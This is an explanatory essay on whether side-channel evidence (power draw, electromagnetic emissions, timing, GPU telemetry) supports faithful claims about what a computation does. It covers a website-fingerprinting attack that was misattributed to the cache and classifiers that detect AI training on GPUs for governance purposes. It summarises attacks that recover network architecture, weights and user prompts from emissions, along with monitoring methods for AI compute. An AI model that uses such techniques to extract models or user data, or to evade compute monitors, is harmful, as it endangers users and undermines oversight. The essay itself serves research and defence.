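# Whether explanations drawn from hardware emissions match what an AI model computes

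## What hardware emissions carry and what a faithful explanation is

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, other than its output, that carries information about the computation. The current a chip draws, the weak electromagnetic field it gives off, its temperature and its running time all depend to some degree on what it is computing. Cryptographers have studied side channels since the mid-1990s, mainly because these can expose secret keys. More recently, researchers have used the same instruments on chips that run neural networks, to infer what kind of job a chip is running, how a network is built, or what text it is processing.

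A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Someone who has every weight can reproduce every output without understanding how the network arrives at it. Interpretability research tries to explain this by examining the network's internal values. Hardware emissions provide information about the computation without access to the software. For any statement based on emissions, researchers need to establish whether it is true of the target model (the network whose computation they want to explain) and what independent record of that computation, or ground truth, could show it to be false.

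### Where the signal comes from

Digital chips compute by switching transistors. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, trace the signal to this switching: when charge moves on or off a transistor's gate, electrons flow, and the flow uses power and produces electromagnetic radiation. In CMOS, the technology of most present chips, the useful part is the dynamic power, which goes into charging a small capacitance whenever a gate's output rises from 0 to 1. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, writes it as

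P_dyn = C_L × V_DD² × P(0→1) × f

where C_L is the capacitance, V_DD the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and P(0→1) the probability that the output rises. On a simple chip the first three stay roughly constant. The last one changes from moment to moment, because it depends on the program and its data. The magnetic field around a wire grows with the current in it, so the field varies with the data too.

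Two different things leak. One is which operation runs. A processor may use one circuit to add two numbers and another to load a number from memory, and the two circuits draw different amounts of power. In a recording of a smart card that encrypts with AES-128, a widely used cipher, the cipher's ten rounds show up as a pattern repeated ten times, plain to the naked eye. (Standaert remarks that this exposes no secret, since everybody knows that AES-128 has ten rounds.)

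Emissions also depend on the data the operation handles. In an example from Gierlichs (2013), the power consumption of a single instruction that moves a value varies with the value's Hamming weight, which is the number of ones in its binary form.

Data leakage is usually far fainter. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces (a trace is one recording of a side-channel signal over time) from a smart card that was encrypting random inputs under one known key. From each trace they took the reading at the moment the card computed a certain byte, then sorted the readings by that byte's last bit. The readings averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 9.7. A guess based on a single reading would be right only about 60% of the time. Over 4,000 traces, however, the averages differ by about fifteen standard errors, so the readings clearly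 depend on the bit.

So it matters a great deal whether the quantity of interest stays the same between runs. A network's weights do, like a cipher's key, so an observer can average measurements over many runs. A user's prompt may be processed only once, although many operations act on it during that run.

### From a computation to a sentence about it

An explanation drawn from hardware emissions is several steps removed from the computation. The computation produces a signal, which an instrument records as a trace. A decoder, which is a statistical or machine-learning model, uses the trace to infer the value of some variable, such as a layer type or a byte. A person or another program then turns that value into an explanation. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

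A chip's power draw is the sum of everything the chip is doing, so the signal itself can be a source of error. Standaert calls the contribution of unrelated computations "algorithmic noise". This noise tends to average out, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake about what causes the signal. A signal can reliably track the variable of interest and still come from another part of the machine, as happened with a website-recognition attack that its designers had attributed to the processor's cache.

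The instrument then fails to record part of what reaches it, and no decoder can recover that part. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of an NVIDIA H200, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. The probe does not respond to steady current, so it could not distinguish two jobs that differed only in their constant draw. They sampled ten million times a second, but a GPU's clock ticks more than a hundred times between samples, with thousands of operations running in parallel.

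The decoder also relies on assumptions, which in older methods take the form of a leakage model, a rule for what signal a given internal value should produce. The most common model assumes that the signal follows the value's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form. The Hamming-distance model instead uses the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. Standaert points out that both models assume every bit contributes equally and a rise from 0 to 1 produces the same signal as a fall from 1 to 0. Real circuits deviate from these assumptions. A decoder that learns from examples doesn't need an explicit rule, but it may learn any difference that separates its training recordings, including the room temperature when they were made.

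Even a perfect decoder can return a variable that reveals less than it seems to. Suppose an observer reads the Hamming weight of a byte without error. Conlwell (2020) calculated how much the observer learns in *Side Channel Considerations for AES Intermediate Rounds*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories. If n of the byte's 256 possible values share the observed weight, the observation yields −log₂(n/256) bits of information.

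| Hamming weight | Byte values with that weight | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 each | 8.00 |
| 1 or 7 | 8 each | 5.00 |
| 2 or 6 | 28 each | 3.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 56 each | 2.19 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.87 |

The most common Hamming weight of a byte, 4, is also the least informative. Seventy of the 256 possible values share it, so an observer who sees a 4 cannot tell which of them passed through the chip. On average, the weight of a uniformly random byte carries about 2.54 of its 8 bits, leaving about 5.5 unknown. Even with perfect equipment, a claim about a byte's exact value based on one weight would be mostly guesswork.

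Analysts can get around this loss when they know the algorithm. Conlwell considers four bytes of a cipher's internal state together with four bytes of its key, 64 unknown bits in all. Eight weight measurements give about 20 bits on average, so one encryption is far from enough. But the key stays the same across encryptions, and occasionally the weights are unusually informative. He estimates that about 26,500 encryptions are enough if the measurements are perfect. He can work out which key bytes are consistent with which weights because the steps of AES are public. Kocher and colleagues also rely on knowing the algorithm when they test a guessed key by computing what it predicts and looking for a matching spike in the averaged traces. These attacks use a known algorithm to find secret data. Someone who wants to explain a neural network is trying to find the algorithm itself, so they lose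 much of the advantage that makes these recoveries possible.

The last link, from variable to explanation, involves no physics, and the explanation can be wrong even if the decoder is always right. Suppose a decoder correctly detects that a language model took longer than usual to process a request. "The model found this question hard" is a further claim, and probably a bad one, since a longer input or a second job on the same chip would have the same effect.

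### Monitoring processors from outside

The idea of monitoring a processor's emissions to tell what it is doing, rather than to steal data from it, developed in a now-completed US military programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS). Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) reported that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was seeking ways to monitor electromagnetic and acoustic emissions, power fluctuations and heat from small embedded devices, using equipment separate from the device. According to DARPA's *LADS* page, the monitor was meant to confirm what software a device was running, and even which instruction or function was executing or which part of memory was in use.

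One system it helped pay for, *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), was designed to detect malicious code on embedded processors from their electromagnetic signal. The researchers first recorded a trusted device running trusted programs. They cut the recordings into short overlapping windows (about 250 clock cycles each on one test board), merged near-duplicates, and stored the result as a dictionary of normal activity. To monitor a device, the system replaces each window of the new signal with the closest dictionary entry and measures how much the rebuilt signal differs from the recorded one. If this error, after smoothing, passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

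Ground truth was easy to get because the researchers had planted the malicious code and knew which runs contained it. On three small control systems, one of them a medical syringe pump, IDEA caught all the infected runs and raised no false alarms, in tests with 25 infected and 25 clean runs per system. Subtle changes to a program's source code were harder to detect. To catch them all, the researchers had to accept false alarms on up to 1% of clean runs for two test programs and up to 12% for a third. They had only 22 modified runs across the three programs. Adding noise to the signal also reduced the chance that the system ranks an infected run above a clean one from 99.6% to 67.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

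A program with twenty nested branches has 1,048,576 possible paths. No training session covers them all, so a legitimate but rare path can look like an intrusion and cause a false alarm. Khan and colleagues say that an alarm marks an anomaly, which may or may not be an attack. IDEA also does not identify the foreign code or its purpose. Its alarm is closer to a notice that the signal differs from everything recorded before than to an explanation.

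IDEA's first author, Haider Khan, compares the work with mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to read a network's algorithm from its internal values, on an undated web page about the paper. He writes that both try to read signatures of a computation well enough to notice when it does something unexpected, though one reads electromagnetic fields and the other reads activation patterns. The comparison is fair for anomaly detection but weaker for explanation, because IDEA starts from recordings of programs that somebody already trusts, and nobody has a dictionary of trusted reasoning for a neural network. The page also says IDEA uses neural networks, whereas the paper describes nearest-neighbour matching against stored signals. Khan may have had in mind a related paper from the same group, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), which lists "neural network"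 among its keywords.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A good explanation has to do more than raise an alarm. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

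They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. It should not rely on the correct answers to the model's task either, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

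Enough is known in general about how language models work that a fluent writer could produce a credible account of what one is doing without looking at an emissions trace. A check on an explanation must therefore be able to refute it, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. The paper cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output even after someone randomises the model's weights, so those methods cannot be explaining the model. The equivalent test for emissions is a negative control, a run in which the experimenter removes the signal or pairs each explanation with the wrong trace. If the explanations are just as good, their content did not come from the chip.

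Researchers who rebuild a network from its emissions often report fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same outputs as the original, whether or not those outputs are correct. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using fidelity to test faithfulness relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They attribute this assumption to the literature and leave its validity open. It is false for programs in general, since two sorting programs can return the same list every time using quite different steps.

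Emissions could help here because the two sorting programs would probably leave different traces, and a test that looks only at outputs would miss the difference. But the same program also leaves different traces on two different chips, or on the same chip when a different amount of work is running beside it. So different traces don't necessarily mean different algorithms.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. With emissions, some of the loss can be measured before any interpretation begins. For example, the Hamming weight of a random byte carries only 2.54 of its 8 bits of information.

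### Six kinds of claim

How hard it is to check a statement depends on what it is about. The claims that researchers make or might make from emissions fall into a rough order:

| Claim | An example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload type | This chip is training a model | The record of jobs run on the chip |
| Layer structure | The network has eight convolution layers | The model's definition |
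| Weights | This weight is 0.37 | The stored weights |
| Processed content | The prompt was about a tax return | The logged input |
| Behaviour | The model is refusing a request | The logged outputs |
| Algorithm | The model adds numbers by carrying digits | A network whose algorithm is known, or an intervention |

An intervention changes one thing in the hardware or the model to see whether the result changes as the explanation predicts. For the first five rows, an experimenter who controls the machine can usually look up the answer, but no log file contains the algorithm.

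Success in one row does not imply success in the next. The label "training" can be correct for thousands of different networks. Layer structure does not determine the weights, since a network has the same layers before and after training but behaves entirely differently. The weights are the same for every user, so they cannot identify a particular prompt. An observer who has recovered the prompt word for word still does not know what the model did with it, let alone what it would do with another.

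The step from behaviour to algorithm is the largest. Two machines can give the same sums even if one carries digits and the other looks up answers in a table. A network's weights and layer structure together determine what it computes, but knowing both does not make the algorithm obvious. Interpretability researchers usually have both, and finding the algorithm is still the hard part of their work.

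A claim lower in the table also does not always depend on those above it. In *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found that every method for extracting weights either recovers the layer structure first or assumes it, so a mistake about the layers can cause errors in the extracted weights. Recovering a network's inputs depends much less on the rest, and only two of the approaches they list take the weights into account.

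Published work covers most of the rows in the table. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy, on a single GPU and on models that their classifier had not seen in training. They also cite earlier studies that recovered network architectures and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from the routing in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Researchers have also used the load on those experts to judge a model's behaviour. These results come from different machines with different degrees of access, and nobody has tested a single network on every row.

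Literature searches have found no published study that derives a network's algorithm from its hardware emissions and then tests the result. Horváth and colleagues sort 27 attacks by whether they target architecture, parameters or inputs, and have no category for algorithms. A lack of suitable test cases cannot fully explain this gap, because researchers can build networks that run an algorithm they already know.

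## A website-recognition attack that worked for the wrong reason

In 2018 a group of security researchers showed that a web page open in one browser tab could identify the site a user was loading in another. Their explanation of how the attack worked, which other researchers accepted, turned out to be mostly wrong. Although the target was a browser rather than an AI model, the case is useful because somebody tested an accepted explanation of a side-channel decoder against the hardware.

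### The cache explanation

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. Programs share its last and largest level, so when one program loads data, it can push out another's. Shusterman, Kang and colleagues (2018) used this sharing in *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*. Their attack ran in a web page that set aside a block of memory the size of the cache and read all of it every two milliseconds for 30 seconds, timing each pass. A pass should take longer if the other tab had pushed part of the block out of the cache. They treated each series of timings, or trace, as a record of how much cache the other tab was using over time.

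The researchers recorded 100 visits to each of 100 popular sites and trained neural networks to identify the site from the trace. On recordings not used for training, accuracy was highest for Chrome on Linux, at 91.4%, compared with 1% for random guessing. It was between 73% and 88% for other mainstream browsers, and 47% for Tor Browser, which limits web pages to a clock that ticks ten times a second.

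The researchers' own software opened every site, so they had complete ground truth for testing the claim that the trace identifies the site. But the site labels can't confirm or refute the second claim, that the trace does so through the cache.

Shusterman and colleagues ran two experiments on Tor Browser to test whether the traces merely followed network traffic. In one, they held the traffic at a constant rate so that only rendering (turning downloaded files into a visible page) could differ between sites, and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 63.9%. In the other, they replayed recorded traffic with no browser running, and accuracy was 51.9%. They reasonably concluded that both traffic and rendering contribute. But the experiments changed what the browser did and did not show by what mechanism that activity affected the trace.

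The researchers also ran the experiment with a program outside the browser that used the processor's built-in event counters to count how often data left the cache. On Firefox, it identified 94.8% of sites. This is decent evidence that a website leaves a recognisable mark in the cache, but it doesn't show that the attack inside the browser, which could only measure time, detected that mark.

### Removing the cache accesses

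Jack Cook tried to reproduce the attack for a course project in 2020, when he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story*, Cook (2024) recalls that his professor, Mengjia Yan, suspected a problem with research in this area but couldn't say what it was. In one experiment, Cook removed the cache measurement. His program counted as fast as it could and recorded the count at short, regular intervals. Accuracy went up, though the change should have ruined the attack if the cache explanation were right.

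Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, repeated the experiment at full scale, with 100 sites and the same type of neural network as before:

| Browser and system | Cache attack (2018) | Counting only |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Linux | 91.4% | 96.6% |
| Chrome, Windows | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Firefox, Linux | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Firefox, Windows | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| Safari, macOS | 72.6% | 96.6% |
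| Tor Browser, Linux | 46.7% | 49.8% |

The comparison is uncontrolled because the left-hand figures are the published ones, from older browsers on different processors, and the websites had changed in the meantime. The differences are statistically significant, but a significance test can't separate the effect of the missing cache accesses from that of three years of other changes.

So Cook and colleagues also ran both programs on one machine against the same version of Chrome. For the cache attack they used a later variant from *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (Shusterman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), which counts the passes through the block completed in a fixed interval. The cache attack identified 78.4% of sites correctly, while plain counting identified 95.7%. The two programs' average traces also had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.87, 0.79 and 0.94 for the three sites compared.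 Evidently, something other than the cache was slowing both programs at the same points.

In a 2023 version of the paper for the magazine *IEEE Micro*, Cook and colleagues write that the better accuracy without memory accesses effectively disproves the attack's reliance on the cache. That claim is too strong if it rests on this experiment alone, because a program that ignores the cache can succeed even if the original gets part of its signal from there. The experiment does show that an attack can do this well without the cache, which was enough to reopen the question of whether the original relied on it.

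### Changing one hardware condition at a time

Cook and colleagues then investigated what did slow the counter down. They rewrote it as a program outside the browser to exclude effects of the browser's scheduling and coarse clock. Then they eliminated possible causes one after another, collecting new traces and training a new classifier each time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

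| Change to the machine | Suspected cause | Sites named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.2% |
| Processor speed fixed at 2.5 GHz | The processor changes speed as the site loads | 94.2% |
| Counter and browser on separate cores | The two programs compete for one core | 94.0% |
| Movable interrupts sent to another core | Signals from devices pause the counter | 88.2% |
| Counter and browser in separate virtual machines | Some other sharing between the programs | 91.6% |

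An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor core stop and handle something urgent, such as a packet arriving at the network card. The interrupted core may be the one running the counter, even though the packet was meant for the other tab. The counter then pauses and reaches a lower number. A site loads in much the same way at every visit, so it produces a similar series of pauses. Interrupts would also pause a program that reads through the cache.

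The standard deviation in the comparable browser experiment was 0.8 points, so the first drop, of 0.2 points, is negligible, and the second, of 1.0, isn't much more meaningful. Removing the movable interrupts (those the operating system can assign to a chosen core) lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. That is a real loss, but the classifier still performed far above chance.

In the last row, accuracy rose by 3.4 points, even though virtual machines should isolate programs more strongly. Cook and colleagues think accuracy may have risen because the host and guest systems both have to process each interrupt, which makes the pauses longer, but they didn't test this explanation.

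A small drop also doesn't mean the condition carried little information, because a classifier retrained without one source can rely on another that reveals the same thing. The figures therefore give the accuracy still possible without a source, not that source's share of the original result.

That left the interrupts that every core has to handle, such as timer interrupts and messages between cores. The operating system can't function without them, so the researchers couldn't turn them off to test their effect. Instead, they used a Linux feature called eBPF to log the time and type of interrupts on one core, while a second program on that core recorded every jump in the clock, which marked a gap when that program had not been running. Interrupts accounted for over 99% of the gaps longer than 100 nanoseconds.

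Cook and colleagues call this a rigorous proof that the counting attack mainly exploits interrupts. That seems fair for the machine they measured, because with the processor's speed fixed, the count depends almost entirely on how long the counter was allowed to run. But they had switched off Turbo Boost, an Intel feature that raises the processor's speed. With it on, they saw many gaps that did not match any time spent in the operating system, and they left those gaps for future work. The evidence is also less direct for the original attack, because the log covers programs that don't sweep the cache.

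### How much the cache still contributed

For the original attack, Cook and colleagues relied on adding noise. They ran both programs on Chrome while a second process either swept the cache continuously or triggered thousands of extra interrupts:

| Program | No added noise | Cache noise | Interrupt noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache sweeping | 78.4% | 76.2% | 55.3% |
| Counting only | 95.7% | 92.6% | 62.0% |

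The cache-sweeping attack lost 2.2 points to cache noise and 23.1 to interrupt noise. If most of its signal came from the cache, one would expect cache noise to hurt it more. The researchers conclude that both attacks may use both sources, with interrupts as the main one.

The 2.2-point loss doesn't measure the cache's contribution. The counting program never sweeps the cache, yet it lost 3.1 points to the same noise. The noise must therefore disturb something besides the other program's cache measurements, perhaps just by taking up processor time, and that disturbance could account for all 2.2 points. The interrupt noise also affects the cache, because it consists of bursts of activity and network requests that use it.

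One older result still supports the cache explanation. When Shusterman and colleagues tested cache noise against their attack in Tor Browser, accuracy fell to chance, even after they retrained the classifier with the noise present. The later noise comparison covered only Chrome and doesn't explain this result. The cache's contribution on Chrome looks small, but nobody has measured it reliably.

### Why accuracy could not reveal the mistake

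The classifier could identify the website from the program's cache measurements, but the explanation wrongly inferred that the cache revealed the site. The measurements also respond to something else, so they can identify the site even if the cache does not. As Cook puts it, reliable prediction proves that a signal is present but does not prove what causes it.

Shusterman and colleagues' original evaluation was careful by the usual standards. They tested the networks on recordings not used in training, tried six combinations of browser and operating system, added 5,000 further sites, and repeated the data collection after 36 days. These tests support the undisputed claim that the attack recognises websites. But every recording contained interrupts as well as cache activity, so each test would have given good results whichever of the two the networks relied on.

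More data would not have revealed the error. A better decoder might even have made the cache explanation look stronger, since it would have extracted more from the interrupts and raised the accuracy. A test for which the two explanations predicted different results exposed the error. If the cache was the source, a program that took no cache measurements should have failed, but it did better than the original attack.

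Interrupts were already known to reveal user activity. Cook and colleagues cite work going back to 1998 that used timing to detect keystrokes, which cause interrupts. *Indirect Meltdown* (2023), a study of attacks on processors, mentions an earlier attack that used interrupts to recognise websites from within a browser, with 81.75% accuracy among ten sites. The missing step was to test whether interrupts could explain this attack too.

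### What the wrong explanation cost

People choose defences based on what they think the cause is. Shusterman and colleagues proposed a program that keeps sweeping the cache to mask the browser's activity. It slowed processor benchmarks by about 5%. On Firefox, an attacker who trained with the masking switched on still identified 73% of sites, down from 79% without it. In hindsight, this small drop suggests that the cache may not have been the cause, though noise can fail to hide a signal for many reasons. They also considered dividing the cache between programs a promising approach, but this would do nothing about interrupts.

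Interrupt noise works better, but it still left the cache-sweeping attack with 55.3% accuracy among 100 sites, and it lengthened the average page load from 3.12 to 3.61 seconds. The strongest defence that Cook and colleagues tested was a browser clock that advances by random amounts at random moments. It reduced the counting attack's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.0%, or to 5.2% when the attacker counted over much longer intervals. This defence depends less on knowing the source of the leak, because any program that measures its own speed needs a usable clock.

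The cache explanation also appears in later work. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (2023) argues that designers of new caches should take this class of attack seriously, and cites browser-based website recognition as evidence of its power. The browser attack supports that argument less than it appears to, though the argument has other support, including tests of secret communication between programs.

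### What this means for claims about AI models

Cook and colleagues list DeepSniffer, which extracts the structure of neural networks, among the side-channel attacks that rely on machine learning. They did not re-examine it, so their result is no evidence that its explanation is wrong, but it does show that high accuracy wouldn't be enough to prove the explanation right.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims only that a trace distinguishes one AI workload from another can be right whatever the physical cause, at least while conditions stay the same. The claim may become false if the operator changes a setting that nobody knew was important. A claim about how a network works is easier to get wrong, since a longer prompt or a second job on the chip can also change the signal.

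The same procedure applies to such cases. Researchers can fix the chip's clock speed, move other jobs elsewhere and give every prompt the same length, checking after each change whether the decoder still works. They can also build a second decoder that has no access to the supposed source. Some causes can't be removed, just as the unavoidable interrupts couldn't be, because a network can't run without its own arithmetic. In those cases, researchers would have to log the computation and compare its timing with the trace, or intervene inside the model.

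Even the corrected explanation identifies only the hardware event that carries the signal, not the part of the page that produces it. Loading weather.com triggers many interrupts of a type that nytimes.com and amazon.com don't trigger, and Cook says his group doesn't know why. Similarly, someone who correctly traced a GPU's emissions to its memory traffic would still need to find out why the network fetched that data.

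## Labelling what a GPU is doing and what its memory holds

The easiest thing to check about a chip is what type of job it is running. Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 study sorted five-second power traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It gives good evidence about the phases of a GPU's work, but little about the arithmetic within them.

### How the researchers knew the right answer

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They ran each model in inference and in three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of an existing model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts only a small fraction, and gradient accumulation processes several batches of text before changing any weights. They recorded each combination ten times and reloaded the model before every run, so that nothing left over from the previous job could affect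 the trace. Another 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle, bring the total to 930 traces.

The researchers started every job themselves, so they knew the correct label before the recording began. A different label from the decoder would be an error.

The decoder is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It first decides whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference. It uses 30 features of the trace, and most of them describe how the signal's power is divided among frequency bands. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. The decoder is 97% accurate, while labelling every trace "training" would be 54.8% accurate, because 510 of the 930 traces are training.

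They also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines the share of a class's traces that the decoder identifies with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Macro-averaging gives the three classes equal weight, so the decoder can't have reached this score by doing well on training and poorly on the 170 inference traces.

### What a held-out split rules out

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the decoder on whole models that they had held out of its training data, so it had to find something that different models have in common when they train. If they had split the recordings at random, some of the ten made while a given model trained would have gone into the decoder's training data and others into the test. The decoder could then have matched each test recording to a near-copy, and a high score would have shown only that the recordings were repeatable.

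They also used texts of 512 tokens and, apart from a few gradient-accumulation runs, gave each model the same batch size for inference and training. The decoder therefore couldn't have recognised training mainly by a larger batch size. One weakness is that three of the 17 models are different sizes of Qwen3, so the training data may have included models closely related to a held-out one.

A higher accuracy score can be weaker evidence when the tasks were recorded differently. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy at telling apart three cryptographic tasks, a small neural network and an idle state. The researchers used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can rearrange by loading a file. But they recorded the AES cipher as 130 samples at full speed, and two of the other tasks and the idle state as 24,500 samples at a hundredth of that speed. A decoder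 could therefore identify AES from the length of the recording, without learning anything about encryption.

Most tasks also had their own circuit file, so a decoder might recognise the circuit on the chip rather than the task. Chowdhury and colleagues removed this second shortcut for two tasks by putting both circuits on the chip and running one at a time. Their perfect score can't show whether the classifier used either shortcut. Recordings of equal length and sampling rate would be a better test.

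### What the training label rests on

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model computes an output from its input. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates how each weight should change to improve that output, and in the optimizer update it changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is the phase that makes training stand out most. It is quieter than the other phases, and its power is spread differently across frequencies. They expect that memory speed limits this phase, which would explain why it is quiet, but the traces alone can't confirm that.

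Almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kHz, and the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Even at 20 kHz, one cycle lasts 50 microseconds, or more than 50,000 ticks of a GPU's clock. When the researchers reduced the sampling rate from about 9.8 million to 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. It was 92.1% at twice that lower rate, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much. A decoder that works this well at such a low rate must be picking up slower changes in how hard the GPU is working, rather than individual multiplications.

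The non-AI class supports the same conclusion. It includes plain matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, and two smaller operations that language models also use. These count as non-AI only because they ran outside a model. The decoder probably separates them from real models by their steadier signal, since each job repeats a single operation. A scientific simulation that alternated between heavy calculation and memory access might be harder to classify.

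*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives a more direct reason not to read the label as a description of the arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it fetches from memory, in 286 configurations that did no training. In 101 of them (35.3%), the intensity was within the range typical of training, so they concluded that a monitor has to look at how the signals change over time.

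The H200 recordings made that pattern unusually easy to see because every job ran in a continuous loop and every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three models, the researchers shortened the gradient accumulation so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. In a training run with longer gaps between updates, a five-second window might contain no update. The decoder would then have to recognise the backward pass alone, and these recordings don't show whether it could.

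The inference recordings also omit decoding, in which a model writes its answer token by token. They cover only prefill, in which it reads the whole prompt at once. Rahman and Tajdari found that memory traffic limits decoding, just as Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to limit the optimizer update. A chatbot that alternates between reading prompts and writing answers might therefore alternate between busy and quiet periods, as training does. If the decoder mistook this pattern for training, it would raise false alarms on ordinary chat servers.

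Quiet periods also have other causes. Gargiulo and Kulp had to add a condition on frequency to a separate rule that looks directly for the dip in power during an update, because an idle or slowed-down GPU also produces a dip. As with the website attack, a decoder can predict the label correctly from a signal that has several possible causes. One could test the role of the update by running the forward and backward passes without it and checking whether the label changes.

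### Estimating how much arithmetic a GPU has done

A monitor could also estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run used. Software can provide a count to check this estimate against by recording the size of every matrix, since multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a 2026 forum post, compares such a count with estimates from the power readings of two older NVIDIA V100 GPUs.

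The post's author ran 88 training configurations and repeatedly fitted the estimator to two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. A simple formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used features of all three signals reduced it to 10.4%.

These training runs used randomly generated tokens, so the models had no language to learn. The GPUs still went through the same phases and did the same amount of arithmetic. An observer could therefore be right that a GPU is training a model, and right about how many operations it has done, even if the model learns nothing useful.

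An earlier post on the same project, *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that the estimator has to be recalibrated for each type of hardware. Energy per operation differs between chips, so an estimator calibrated on one could be consistently wrong on another, even if its errors on the first were small.

### Whether the labels transfer to other devices

A decoder trained on one chip can also fail on another copy of the same chip. *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019) describes a neural network that attacks encryption chips through their power traces. The network was at least 99.99% accurate on the chip it was trained on, but averaged 61.98% across 30 devices. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) attributes such failures to slight electrical differences between copies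 of a design. It also describes an experiment in which a model trained on four devices reached 99.9% accuracy on a fifth, although training on several devices requires more data and isn't guaranteed to work.

Workload labels ought to transfer better, because they depend on slow changes in activity rather than on the tiny differences that reveal a key. Gargiulo and Kulp had only one H200 and say the question remains open. The best evidence comes from telemetry, the readings of a GPU's own sensors. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models.

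Telemetry reaches the observer through software, so it needs to be checked separately. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power on one desktop computer with readings from a plug at the wall. Over 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt of reported GPU power corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, with a correlation of 0.895. The telemetry evidently followed real power use on that machine.

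Their classifier and the H200 decoder faced different tests:

| Signal | Left out of the decoder's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Individual runs | 98.2% |
| Telemetry | Whole workloads | 97.6% |
| Telemetry | A whole GPU model | 99.4% or more |
| Power probe, one H200 | Whole language models | 97% |

These figures come from different sets of runs, and the last row covers three classes rather than two, so small differences between them mean little. (For the worst result on a new GPU model, the telemetry paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.8% in its table.) The same programs may have run on several GPUs, so the third row, which looks like the hardest test, may include new GPUs running programs the classifier saw in training. Those cases are easier than a new program on a new GPU.

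The telemetry result also depends on variety in the training data. Accuracy stayed above 90% when Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another. But accuracy often fell below 50%, worse than random guessing between two equally common classes, when they trained it on a consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre one.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, tests a verifier on a single GPU. The verifier was built only from power telemetry recorded while Llama models were training, and it measures how far a new trace is from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the examples. Inference was further away, but so was the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words,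 was near the boundary.

The ResNet-50 result is an error if the claim is "this GPU is training a neural network", but the verifier was right to place it far away if the claim is "this GPU is training a model like Llama". It is also unclear which of these claims the H200 decoder can support, because all its training examples are language models and none of its non-AI examples involves training another kind of network.

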